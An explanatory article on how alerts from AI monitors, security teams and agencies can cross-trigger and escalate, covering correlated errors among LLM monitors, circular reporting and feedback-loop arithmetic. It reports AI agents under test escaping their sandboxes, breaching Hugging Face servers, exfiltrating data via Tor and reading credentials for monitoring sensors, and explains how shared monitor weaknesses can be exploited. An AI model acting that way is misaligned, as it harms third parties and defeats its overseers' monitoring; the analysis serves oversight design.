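# Unintended escalation between AI monitors and security agencies that act on the same signals

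## Who watches AI systems, and what escalation means

Many separate organisations now watch what AI systems do. The companies that build them run automated checks, and security staff at other companies look out for intruders of any kind. Government institutes test new models, regulators and police investigate harm, and intelligence services monitor traffic on foreign networks. These organisations often look at traces of the same event without knowing that others are looking too, and one organisation's reaction can look like a new threat to another. Unintended escalation is a move to a more serious response that none of them wanted, caused by an error or by steps whose effect on the others nobody foresaw. Armies, intelligence analysts and financial regulators have long dealt with this problem. It became a practical matter in AI in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed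 that models under test had broken into real systems outside the company, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### One event and three partial views

Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent, a model that can run programs and use a network by itself, on a hacking exercise inside what should be a closed network. Late on a Friday, the agent finds a way out and starts trying passwords on a software company's server. The developer's monitor, an automated system that watches data and raises an alert when something looks dangerous, flags the outgoing traffic. The engineer on call can read every command the agent ran but can't see the commands' effects on outside systems. The software company's security staff can see thousands of login attempts from rented cloud machines but can't tell who rented them or why. Meanwhile, analysts at a government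 cyber agency, who don't know that a test is under way, notice the same machines contacting addresses in several countries.

Each of these observations is a signal, something that a monitor or a person treats as evidence of a threat. At the software company, the signal crosses a threshold and produces an alert, a message that someone should investigate or act. The staff there judge from the speed of the attempts that a foreign state is probably behind them, and they report this to the agency. The agency responds by quietly probing the cloud machines to find out who controls them, as it does every week. To the developer, those probes look like connections from an unknown source to the machines its agent has been using. The monitor raises another alert, the engineer concludes that an outsider has taken control of the agent, and by midnight the developer has reported this to the agency as well.

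The agency now holds two reports of a hostile operation, and its own probing produced one of them. The only real event was a test that went astray, and everyone responded sensibly to the information they had. The chain runs from signal to alert to report to response, and the response creates a new signal. In this last step, called cross-triggering, one organisation's alert or response sets off another. The chain can then start again at a more serious level even though no new threat has appeared.

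### The oversight bodies

An oversight body is any organisation that can investigate or act on what an AI system does. The main kinds differ a good deal in what they can see and how much force they can use.

| Oversight body | What it can see | What it can do | Where its view overlaps with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety and security staff | The agent's commands and outputs, its network connections, customer accounts | Stop a test, restrict a model, suspend an account, notify others | Traffic, with the target's defenders; model behaviour, with government institutes |
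| Defenders of a company that agents touch | Server logs, login attempts, altered files | Block traffic, isolate machines, replace passwords, publish a warning | The developer's traffic, from the receiving end |
| Government institute that tests models | Full records of its own tests, sometimes with developers' safety filters off | Stop its tests, tell developers and victims, publish findings | The developer's models, under other conditions |
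| Regulator or state attorney general | Incident reports, complaints, documents it demands | Investigate, fine, sue | The developer's records, often weeks or months later |
| Police | Victims' complaints, seized equipment, data obtained under warrant | Search, seize, arrest | The victim's logs and the developer's account data |
| Intelligence service or national cyber agency | Intercepted traffic, foreign networks, secret sources | Warn, probe or disrupt machines, advise a government on the use of force | Potentially anyone's traffic, though few others can see its work |

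Extensive data from the target of an attack does not make up for missing information from the AI's developer. When an AI agent broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's defenders reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and still did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI investigated and found that its own models had carried out the breach during an internal test.

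A body can also belong in two rows. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, monitors AI systems, but its tests also produce activity that others monitor. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how general security monitoring picked up data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert and later notified the software platform GitHub and others the agents had targeted. The behaviour had gone undetected for three days because AISI had no monitor built to follow the test itself.

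Monitors and agencies also act at different speeds. Software can block an address or suspend an account in seconds, on very little evidence. An agency able to check that evidence may need days to do so, and by then someone else has already treated the block as a signal.

### What counts as escalation

The fullest account of escalation comes from the study of war. Morgan, Mueller and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, wrote *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) for the US Air Force after war games had repeatedly run out of control. They count an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict as escalation only if it crosses a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. Because thresholds depend on what the participants consider significant, one side can cross one without realising it. In 1995 NATO planners chose cruise missiles for an attack on an air-defence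 site in western Bosnia purely because they suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the missiles' first use in the campaign as a major escalation.

The definition needs a small change to fit oversight bodies, since they are not at war with one another. Escalation here means a move to a more serious level of response, for instance from a log entry to an investigation, a shutdown or, at the extreme, the use of force. The point about thresholds still applies. In the invented case, probing that the agency considered routine looked to the developer like an attack.

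Morgan and colleagues distinguish three ways escalation can happen. Deliberate escalation is the easiest to recognise. Someone knowingly takes a more serious step because they expect to gain by it, as Germany did when it began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War.

Escalation is inadvertent when one side takes a step deliberately but does not realise how the other side will regard it. In late 1950, United Nations forces advanced into North Korea after their leaders had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. Chinese leaders had tried to warn them, but too subtly, and did not realise that the US government had missed the warning. China intervened, and the war continued for two more years.

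Accidental escalation begins with an event that nobody in charge intended. On 24 August 1940 a small group of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. Accidental escalation also includes cases where units follow standing procedures that their leaders do not know about, a familiar hazard wherever software acts on rules written years ago.

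Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation need different remedies. Threats of punishment, or defences that would make the step useless, can deter a party that means to escalate. Neither works on a party that does not know it is escalating, which needs to learn where the other side's thresholds are. Training, clear rules and reliable equipment help prevent accidents, but measures that deter an enemy may make accidents more likely.

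Deterrence is of little use among oversight bodies, because none of them wants to frighten the others. The most worrying case is a deliberate response to a false report, which Morgan and colleagues mention only briefly. Suppose the agency in the example deliberates and decides to disable the cloud machines because two reports agree. If the reports are false, the agency has escalated both deliberately and by mistake. Someone would then have to decide to de-escalate, since Morgan and colleagues observe that accidental de-escalation is "essentially unheard of".

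How far such a process can escalate is disputed. According to an essay from the MIT Center for International Studies, truly inadvertent wars are rare, and few conflicts in history have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This is a good reason not to assume that a stray login attempt will lead to war. But the argument covers only the most serious steps, which leaders must authorise, and cutting off a cloud provider's traffic doesn't require a minister's approval. Authorisation is also a weaker safeguard if leaders are authorising a response to an attack that never took place.

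### A failure among parties on the same side

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures in groups of AI agents by the agents' goals. Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. Conflict is failure among agents whose goals differ but overlap. The paper uses the word broadly, for any outcome that could have been better for someone without being worse for anyone else. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, as when competing sellers' pricing programs learn to keep prices high.

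One of their experiments shows how easily miscoordination can arise. They trained two copies of a language model, GPT-3.5, to make driving decisions. One copy learned the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations before this training and in 31 of 40 afterwards. The model is old and the experiment small, but the result does not depend on poor driving, since each copy followed a sensible rule that was incompatible with the other's. The agency's habit of probing quietly and the engineer's habit of treating unknown connections as hostile conflict in the same way.

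Oversight bodies are human organisations whose goals never coincide completely. The software company wants its service back, the police want the evidence intact, and the agency wants to keep its methods secret. By the strict definition, their failures therefore count as conflict rather than miscoordination. But Hammond and colleagues allow that miscoordination also occurs where goals mostly coincide, which better describes the invented case, since every party would have been glad to learn that it was watching a test. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination among AI agents to become easier to solve as the agents get better at communicating, but to remain hard where complexity, delay or privacy prevents communication. Oversight bodies face all of these obstacles as well as secrecy laws.

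Several of the risk factors in the same work apply directly: private information, simultaneous failures in systems that share an underlying model, and feedback loops between systems that react to each other. Collusion also matters because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, many proposals for safe AI depend on systems not cooperating, for example when one model checks another. Linking all the monitors would prevent some miscoordination, but it could also remove the independence that makes it worth having more than one.

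### How often a single alert is right

How much to trust a monitor's alert depends on three rates. The hit rate is the share of threats that trigger an alert. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that trigger one. The base rate is the share of all events that are threats.

Take a monitor that catches 90% of threats and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events, in a setting where 1 event in 10,000 is a threat. Out of a million events, 100 are threats, and the monitor catches 90 of them. The other 999,900 are harmless, and 1% of those is 9,999 false alarms. That makes 10,089 alerts, of which 90 are right, or about 0.9%. In general:

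probability that an alert is right = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ (hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The probability that an alert signals a real threat is about 0.9%, roughly a hundredth of the 90% or 99% that most people would first guess. The alert still raises the probability almost ninetyfold, from 0.01%, which is an excellent reason to investigate but a very poor reason to shut anything down. Catching more threats would hardly help, because even with a perfect hit rate the probability would be just under 1%. For an alert to be right half the time, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000 harmless events.

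The base rate depends on where the monitor is used, and it can differ enormously between organizations. In the tests that AISI reported on, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, about 8%. If a monitor with the same hit and false alarm rates were applied to whole runs like those, about 89% of its alerts would be correct. The comparison is rough because runs and network events are different units. Still, a developer who knows that a permissive test is under way has good reason to believe the monitor, but an agency that receives only the alert cannot tell whether its chance of being correct is 1% or 90%.

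Having monitors raise fewer alerts doesn't solve the problem, because they then miss more threats. Suppose a stricter setting cuts the false alarm rate to 0.1% and the hit rate to 60%. Nearly 6% of alerts are then right, six times the earlier share, but the monitor misses 40 threats in every million events instead of 10.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows that an incident can get worse even after a monitor detects it. Axios reported that on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents moving through the company's network using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided that the test could continue. In July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also read stored credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own monitoring tool, so a lack of alerts may not mean that a network is safe. Other oversight bodies still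 became involved. By late August the Alabama attorney general's office had sent OpenAI a subpoena, and attorneys general in other states had asked the company to preserve its documents.

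## Why two alerts may be only one piece of evidence

An alert with a 0.9% chance of being right needs checking, and most organisations would feel much surer if a second monitor agreed. How much surer they should feel depends on whether the second alert is corroboration, meaning evidence independent of the first source. Two monitors can examine an event separately and still make the same mistake because they run on similar models or learned from similar data. Sometimes the second body never examined the event and is repeating, perhaps unknowingly, what the first reported. In the invented case, the agency was ready to disable the cloud machines because two reports agreed.

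### What a second alert is worth

Suppose a second monitor joins the one in the earlier calculation, where 1 event in 10,000 is a threat. It has the same 90% hit rate and 1% false alarm rate, and the two monitors' errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. A million events include 100 threats, and both monitors catch 81 of them (0.9 × 0.9 = 81%). Both also raise a false alarm on about 100 of the 999,900 harmless events (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%). About 181 events therefore set off both monitors, and 81 of those, or about 45%, are threats.

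Real monitors often stumble over the same things. A nightly backup that moves a lot of data can fool both, and so can a harmless script that resembles an attack tool. Correlation measures this tendency on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means errors that always coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models make the same mistake. For monitors with false alarm rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their false alarms, it reads:

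joint false alarm rate = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared causes. With both rates at 1% and a correlation of 0.5:

0.01 × 0.01 + 0.5 × √(0.01 × 0.99) × √(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.0001 + 0.00495 = 0.00505

That is about 5,050 double false alarms in a million events instead of 100. Correlation also makes the monitors catch the same threats slightly more often. If their misses also have a correlation of 0.5, both monitors catch 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 85.5% of threats, or about 86. About 86 of 5,135 double alerts are then correct, or 1.7%.

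When one of these monitors raises a false alarm, the other also raises one about half the time, whereas an independent monitor would do so 1% of the time. When the threat is real, the other raises an alert 95% of the time. A second alert is therefore less than twice as likely when there is a threat as when there isn't, whereas an alert from an independent monitor would be 90 times as likely.

| Correlation between the monitors' errors | Double false alarms in a million events | Chance that a double alert is right |
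|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 199 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 1,090 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 5,050 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Even a weak correlation between two systems' false alarms removes most of the second alert's value as evidence. When false alarms are rare, two almost never coincide by chance, so a slight shared weakness can cause most of the coincidences. If each system raises a false alarm about 1% of the time, a correlation of 0.01, which few people would notice in practice, doubles the number of coincidences.

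### How far language models err together

Many AI monitors are language models that read logs or transcripts and judge whether something is wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how similar language models' errors are. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer.

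When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with about 13% for random picks. On the second, where each question has three wrong options, they did so 60% of the time, compared with a third for random picks. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but accurate models made similar errors even when they shared neither. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

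Matching wrong answers are a warning sign, but they are not the correlation in the formula. A monitor either raises an alert or doesn't, so two monitors that are wrong about an event are always wrong in the same way. What counts is how often they are wrong about the same event. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, came closer with a measure that removes the agreement to be expected from accuracy alone. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. The measure takes the agreement beyond that expected level and divides it by the most that was possible:

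similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend. In a second experiment, nine models judged other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct solutions. All nine favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after an adjustment for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version. A monitor from the same family as the agent it watches may likewise overlook the agent's mistakes because it makes similar ones. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their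 evidence is correlational, and they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

Later measurements put the correlation itself in a range that matters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences for which 100 people had already given their own answers. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Survey statisticians have a formula for the number of independent voters that a group of k correlated ones is worth:

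effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

For nine models, the formula gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more models hardly helps, because the result cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is about 2.6 here. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

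Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, each picked the better of two responses 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and pairs of them erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If the two monitors in the example had that correlation, a double alert would be right 1.5% of the time. When Hossain and colleagues paired leading models with small open-weight ones, the correlation was only 0.07. At that correlation, a double alert would be right about 9% of the time, but this assumes a 90% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate, which small models would struggle to maintain.

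Choosing a monitor from another developer helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge the same true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly under another method of reading the verdicts. In the two-monitor example, the same drop in correlation would raise the chance that a double alert is right from 2.2% to 3.0%.

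The problem is worse when two bodies buy the same model. *MortarBench* (2026) gave models each of its mortgage-lending questions twice, with a fresh set of documents the second time. A Gemini model was 10.7 times as likely to get the second version wrong after getting the first wrong as after getting it right. The ratio for GPT-5.5 was 6.8. The models were mostly repeating a false belief rather than guessing, so a second check by the same model adds little evidence.

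Not every study finds that models' errors are strongly correlated. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors on 62 tasks. Yet in Kohli's test, an earlier Claude and an earlier Gemini had the highest correlation of any pair, 0.60. Chance has a large effect on a result from only 62 tasks, but the correlation probably also depends on the kind of work, so a figure measured on one kind shouldn't be assumed to hold for another.

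A second alert does not always add much evidence, even when the two monitors make different errors. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested models that screen harmful content. One small Llama model flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while an OLMo model flagged 10% and missed 54%. Because the Llama model flags nearly everything, it is only about 1.08 times as likely to flag a harmful item as a harmless one, so its agreement with another model adds almost no evidence.

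All these models were answering questions or judging text, not looking for intruders on a network. The correlation of 0.5 in the example is therefore still an assumption, though it is well within the range researchers have found for capable models.

### One report that comes back as several

Correlated monitors have at least each examined the event. But in circular reporting, a single report comes back through other organizations, and the recipients count it as new evidence. The best-documented case concerns papers that purported to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger.

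In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports about an agreement for Iraq to obtain 500 tons of uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium* traces them to the Italian government. One report included a purported text of the agreement, but the CIA did not have the document itself. After reading the US Defense Intelligence Agency's assessment of the claim, Vice President Dick Cheney asked the CIA for its view. The CIA replied that the intelligence came "exclusively" from one foreign service's report, which lacked crucial details.

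Later reports repeated the claim without that caveat. In July 2002 the US Department of Energy listed the Niger deal as one of three signs that Iraq might be rebuilding its nuclear programme. In October a joint estimate by the US intelligence agencies included the story too, drawing its nuclear section largely from earlier papers by the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Energy Department's experts rejected the estimate's main argument, which concerned aluminium tubes, but still endorsed its conclusion, partly because of Niger. Because they had rejected the main argument, their agreement looked like an independent second opinion.

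In February 2002 the CIA did seek new evidence, sending a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger. A former prime minister told him that he knew of no such contract but that an Iraqi delegation had visited in 1999. According to the US Senate intelligence committee's *Niger Conclusions* of 2004, most analysts took this as further support for the original reports, while State Department analysts took it as support for their doubts. Even independent evidence did little to correct the error, because each side interpreted it to fit what it already believed.

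France had also assessed that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, which added to the impression of agreement. On 4 March 2003, the US government learned that the French had relied on the same documents, according to a passage of the Senate committee's report quoted by the blog Talking Points Memo. French officials later gave a different account, telling the Los Angeles Times for *French Told CIA of Bogus Intelligence* that they had doubted the claim and told the CIA so.

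By then the United States had had the papers for five months. An Italian journalist had given them to the US embassy in Rome in October 2002, and State Department analysts soon suspected a forgery. The CIA did not obtain copies for months and, according to the Senate committee, did not examine them carefully when it had them. President George W. Bush told Congress in January 2003 that the British government had learned of Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Africa. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, recognised the forgery almost immediately. The papers mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. One of the early intelligence reports contained the same mistake, so the clue had been available for about a year.

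On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the documents were "in fact not authentic" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2004). The CIA agreed four days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*, and withdrew its three original reports in April, after the invasion had begun. More than a year later, the Senate committee found that the agencies still had not published a correction to their joint estimate.

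The uranium claim was a minor part of the case for war, and the joint estimate left it out of its main findings. The committee considered it reasonable for analysts to take the claim seriously until the documents arrived. But three reports, several agencies' assessments and an ally's judgement could all be traced to one bundle of forged papers.

Britain's part is less clear. Officials told The Washington Times (2003) that their intelligence was genuine and that MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had not seen the fake papers until after the IAEA denounced them. Later inquiries in both countries found the claim might have had a firmer basis than critics believed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merit Seen in Claims That Iraq Sought Uranium*. An outsider who cannot see a secret source cannot tell whether it is a second source or a repeat of the first.

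Software can complete the same circle in days. In 2010 Magnus Kalkuhl, an analyst at the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, described an experiment in which the company created 20 harmless files and marked ten of them as malicious in its own product. It then uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus programs and shares the results with their makers. Ten days later, other companies' products were also flagging all ten marked files, with as many as 14 products flagging some of them. Kalkuhl thought overcautious detection rules might explain some of this, but that copying clearly explained part of it. Anyone who looked up one of these files would have seen up to 15 products agreeing, including Kaspersky's, and might well have deleted it.

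Attackers can also exploit this weakness. In 2015 Reuters reported that former employees had accused Kaspersky of tricking rivals into flagging important harmless files, which the company denied. An attacker who knows which monitors copy from which needs to fool only one of them. In AI oversight, a shared list of suspicious addresses could have the same role as VirusTotal. If a developer's monitor lists an address by mistake, the defenders of ten companies may block it, and an agency may then receive ten reports about it.

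### Keeping track of where a report came from

A record of origin that stays attached to every report would break this circle. It would identify the original observation, who made it, when, and with which instrument or model, and list any earlier reports the writer relied on. A recipient of two reports could then trace both back and count the separate observations behind them. Most reports of the Niger claim would have traced back to the same papers. For Kaspersky's files, an entry marked as copied would not have counted as a separate observation.

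Engineers already build such records into some alarm systems. *Veritas-RPM* (Misro, Sharma and Gowda, 2026) describes software that filters alarms from patients monitored at home. According to studies, 74–99% of these alarms need no action. The software tags each value by its source: a device, the patient, the medical record or a language model's inference. The tag stays with the value at every later step, and a language model's inference cannot suppress an alarm without a person's confirmation.

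In simulation, the system suppressed 82 of 98 types of false alarm. Most of its failures came when several signals conflicted, which is when several oversight bodies would need it. The test is weak evidence of safety because all 98 cases were false alarms, so a program that suppressed every alert would have scored perfectly. The test does show that carrying tags through a chain of automated decisions is technically easy.

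Human analysts need a rule as well as a tag. Since 2007, Intelligence Community Directive 206 has required analysts at US intelligence agencies to cite the reports behind their conclusions and describe the strengths and weaknesses of their sources. The Niger case suggests that this description should stay next to the claim. The CIA's remark about a single source went to the vice president's office, but later papers omitted it. The State Department's dissent was in the joint estimate, but editors had accidentally put it in a section on aluminium tubes, about 60 pages from the passage it disputed.

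Records of origin can be incomplete because intelligence services often refuse to name their sources, even to allies. A forged document can also have an accurate record of who passed it to whom. The records don't reveal correlated errors either. If two monitors each analyze the network traffic, the records will show two separate origins, even if both monitors run on the same model and misread the traffic in the same way.

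Someone has to compare the monitors' mistakes to find the errors they share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an error shared by every evaluator produces no disagreement, so looking for disagreement between the monitors won't reveal it. Hossain and colleagues recommend a trusted set of about 100 examples with known answers. That is far too few for the monitors in the example, because each would raise only about one false alarm in 100 harmless events.

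But where threats are rare, ordinary traffic can show whether two monitors are independent. Independent monitors with the rates in the example would both raise an alert on about 181 events in a million, whereas monitors with a correlation of 0.5 would do so on more than 5,000. Two bodies could see the difference by comparing their lists of alerts, without first establishing which alerts were right. A wave of real attacks could also raise the number of shared alerts, so they would have to investigate a sample before drawing a conclusion.

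Gorbett and colleagues offer another test that needs no answer key. They give two models a pair of contradictory claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they have certainly shared an error. The test misses the worse case, in which both models confidently reject the true claim and accept the false one. Models that have learned to be consistent make mostly this kind of error.

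### Combining reports whose overlap nobody knows

Sometimes a body has to combine two reports before anyone can work out how much they share. Engineers met this problem in sensor networks, where a position estimate can pass from sensor to sensor and return to the one that produced it. In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a solution called covariance intersection, which combines two estimates without overstating the precision of the result, whatever the correlation between their errors.

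The method works with variance, the average squared error of an estimate, so that a small variance means a precise estimate. If two estimates are independent, a statistician adds up their precisions, which are 1 divided by each variance. Covariance intersection gives them weights that sum to one:

1 ÷ combined variance = w ÷ variance of A + (1 − w) ÷ variance of B

The user chooses the weight w, between 0 and 1, that makes the combined variance smallest. The combined estimate is an average of A and B, with each counted in proportion to its weighted precision. For several quantities at once, the same formula applies with covariance matrices, which are tables that also record how the errors in different quantities vary together.

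Suppose a developer's AI agent attacks a company, and the developer and the company's defenders each estimate when the intrusion began and how many machines it reached. In suitable units, the developer's estimates have a variance of 1 for the time and 9 for the machines, and the defenders' have a variance of 9 for the time and 1 for the machines. With equal weights, the combined precision (the inverse of variance) for each quantity is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/9 = 0.556, which gives a variance of 1.8. Together they know both quantities fairly well, whereas each alone knew one well and the other badly. If they had assumed that their errors were independent, they would have calculated a variance of 0.9 and claimed twice the precision they could safely claim.

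The method gains nothing on a single quantity, since the best choice of w keeps the more precise estimate and ignores the other. The same weighting has a similar result when applied to the yes-or-no question of whether a threat exists. An alert in the example multiplies the odds of a threat by 90. Two such alerts with weights of one half multiply them by √90 × √90, or 90, so the chance of a threat stays at 0.9%. The method therefore helps when bodies know about different aspects of an event, but hardly at all when they all answer the same question. It also assumes that each body's stated variance is correct. If both believe the same forged log, the combined estimate will be as wrong as theirs.

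### Does discounting let real threats through?

Discounting agreement by a fixed formula can do harm. A real attack also sets off several monitors at once, and an agency that has learned to distrust agreement may wait while the attack continues. Hossain and colleagues provide some support for this worry with a test of a rule that gives less weight to agreement among judges whose errors correlate. In their setting, a small group of judges shared a weakness. When that weakness affected 20% of the examples, the rule selected correct verdicts 3.3 percentage points less often than an ordinary vote. The measured correlation between votes fell as the problem grew worse, so the judges looked more independent.

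Discounting the second alert too much is also a mistake. If two monitors are independent but an agency assumes their correlation is 0.5, it will put the chance of a threat at 1.7% when the true chance is 45%. The agency therefore has reason to measure the correlation and to seek another kind of evidence, such as a phone call to the developer or confirmation by a second type of sensor.

A double alert still deserves an investigation, because even with the discount it is more likely to be right than a single alert, which already justified one. But the discount affects how drastic a response the alerts can support. A response is worth making when the chance of a threat, multiplied by the harm the response would prevent, exceeds the chance of a false alarm, multiplied by the harm of responding by mistake. If the chance of a threat is 45%, the harm prevented has to be only about 1.2 times the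 harm of a mistake. If the chance is 1.7%, it has to be about 59 times as large. Pausing a test for an hour may well meet that standard, but disabling a cloud provider's machines in several countries probably won't, unless the suspected attack is extremely serious.

Shared errors also make monitors miss the same threats, which an agency that assumes independence will overlook. If two monitors each detect 90% of threats and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1 threat in 100. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%, so both will miss five or six threats in 100. An agency that trusts its monitors when both raise an alert will also trust them when neither does, and it will have less reason to pay for a monitor that works differently and might catch some of the threats they both miss.

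## How one body's response becomes another's alarm

A record of origin would show when several bodies had copied the same report, but it would not help with cross-triggering, where every alert describes a real event. In the invented case, the agency probed the cloud machines, and the developer's monitor correctly detected the probing. Anyone who traced the two reports back would find two separate observations made with different instruments. Only someone who also knew about the agency's probing could tell that the agency had caused the second one.

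### The arithmetic of a loop

Suppose that each alert at the developer leads it to do something visible, such as filing a report or cutting off an address, and that this causes an average of 0.6 alerts at the agency. Each alert at the agency causes an average of 0.5 alerts at the developer in the same way. Each alert at the developer therefore leads to an average of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 new alerts there. This is the loop gain, the average number of new alerts a body receives back, through others, for each alert it raises.

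Those 0.3 alerts cause another 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 on the next trip round the loop, then 0.027, and so on. For a single alert that comes from outside:

alerts at A = 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.43

alerts at B = 0.6 × 1.43 ≈ 0.86

One event has become about 2.3 alerts, which is only a nuisance. Suppose that after a frightening incident both bodies lower their thresholds, so that B raises 1.2 alerts for each one at A, and A raises 0.9 for each one at B. The loop gain becomes 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. Each trip round the loop now produces more alerts than the last, so the total grows without limit.

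| Who lowers the threshold | Alerts at B per alert at A | Alerts at A per alert at B | Loop gain | Total alerts at A | Total alerts at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.43 | 0.86 |
| A only | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 2.17 | 1.30 |
| B only | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| Both | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.08 | No limit | No limit |

Either change alone would have left the loop stable. The loop's gain is the product of how strongly each body responds to the other, and each body sees only its own response. Two cautious security teams can therefore each make a defensible decision on the same morning and together create a runaway loop.

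The two bodies might not discover the problem for some time. At a gain of 1.08, the average number of alerts doubles only about every nine trips. If the number of alerts that each alert causes follows a Poisson distribution, as counts of independent events usually do, about 92% of outside alerts at A die out by chance and 8% start a chain that keeps growing. The bodies would then have a more than 40% chance of getting through ten incidents without trouble, and they could easily take that record as proof that their arrangements were sound.

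### More than two bodies

For a larger group, the same reasoning needs a trigger matrix, a table with a row and a column for each body that lists how many alerts an alert at one body causes on average at another. *Generating Functions and Stability Study of Multivariate Self-Excited Epidemic Processes* (2011) uses such a matrix for events of many types and gives the condition for stability, which is that the matrix's largest eigenvalue must be below 1. Multiplying a list of current alerts by the matrix gives the average number one step later, and over many steps the total grows or shrinks by a factor equal to this eigenvalue per step. With two bodies, the factor is the square root of the loop gain, because a trip round the loop takes two steps. In the first example it is √0.3, or about 0.55.

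The matrix also gives the totals when alerts keep arriving from outside at several bodies. *Nonlinear Hawkes Processes* (2013) states the formula for the long-run rates:

total alerts = (I − K)⁻¹ × outside alerts

Here K is the trigger matrix and I is the matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With the original figures of 0.6 and 0.5, if A and B each receive ten outside alerts a day, A will record about 21 daily alerts and B about 23. More than half of these 44 alerts are echoes, even though the loop is well within the stable range.

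Adding bodies can make a group unstable even if none of them becomes more sensitive. Suppose an alert at any body causes 0.4 alerts at each of the others. With two bodies, the loop gain is 0.16. With three, the largest eigenvalue is 0.8, and one outside alert grows to five in total. With four, it is 1.2, and the alerts multiply without limit. Each pair still has a loop gain of 0.16, so reviewing the pairs separately would not reveal the instability.

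Statisticians call this kind of system a Hawkes process, after Alan Hawkes, who introduced it in 1971. Each event temporarily raises the chance of more events, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. *Mixing properties for multivariate Hawkes processes* (2023) describes the process as a set of families. Outside events arrive at random and each starts a family, in which every member produces children at random. According to *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (2024), the process avoids exploding if and only if the largest eigenvalue is below 1.

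The Hawkes version also accounts for timing. A curve describes how strongly an event stimulates others over time, and the area under that curve is the entry in the trigger matrix. Delaying a reaction shifts the curve without changing its area. A hold therefore slows a chain of reactions, but it lowers the loop gain only if someone uses the wait to check the alert.

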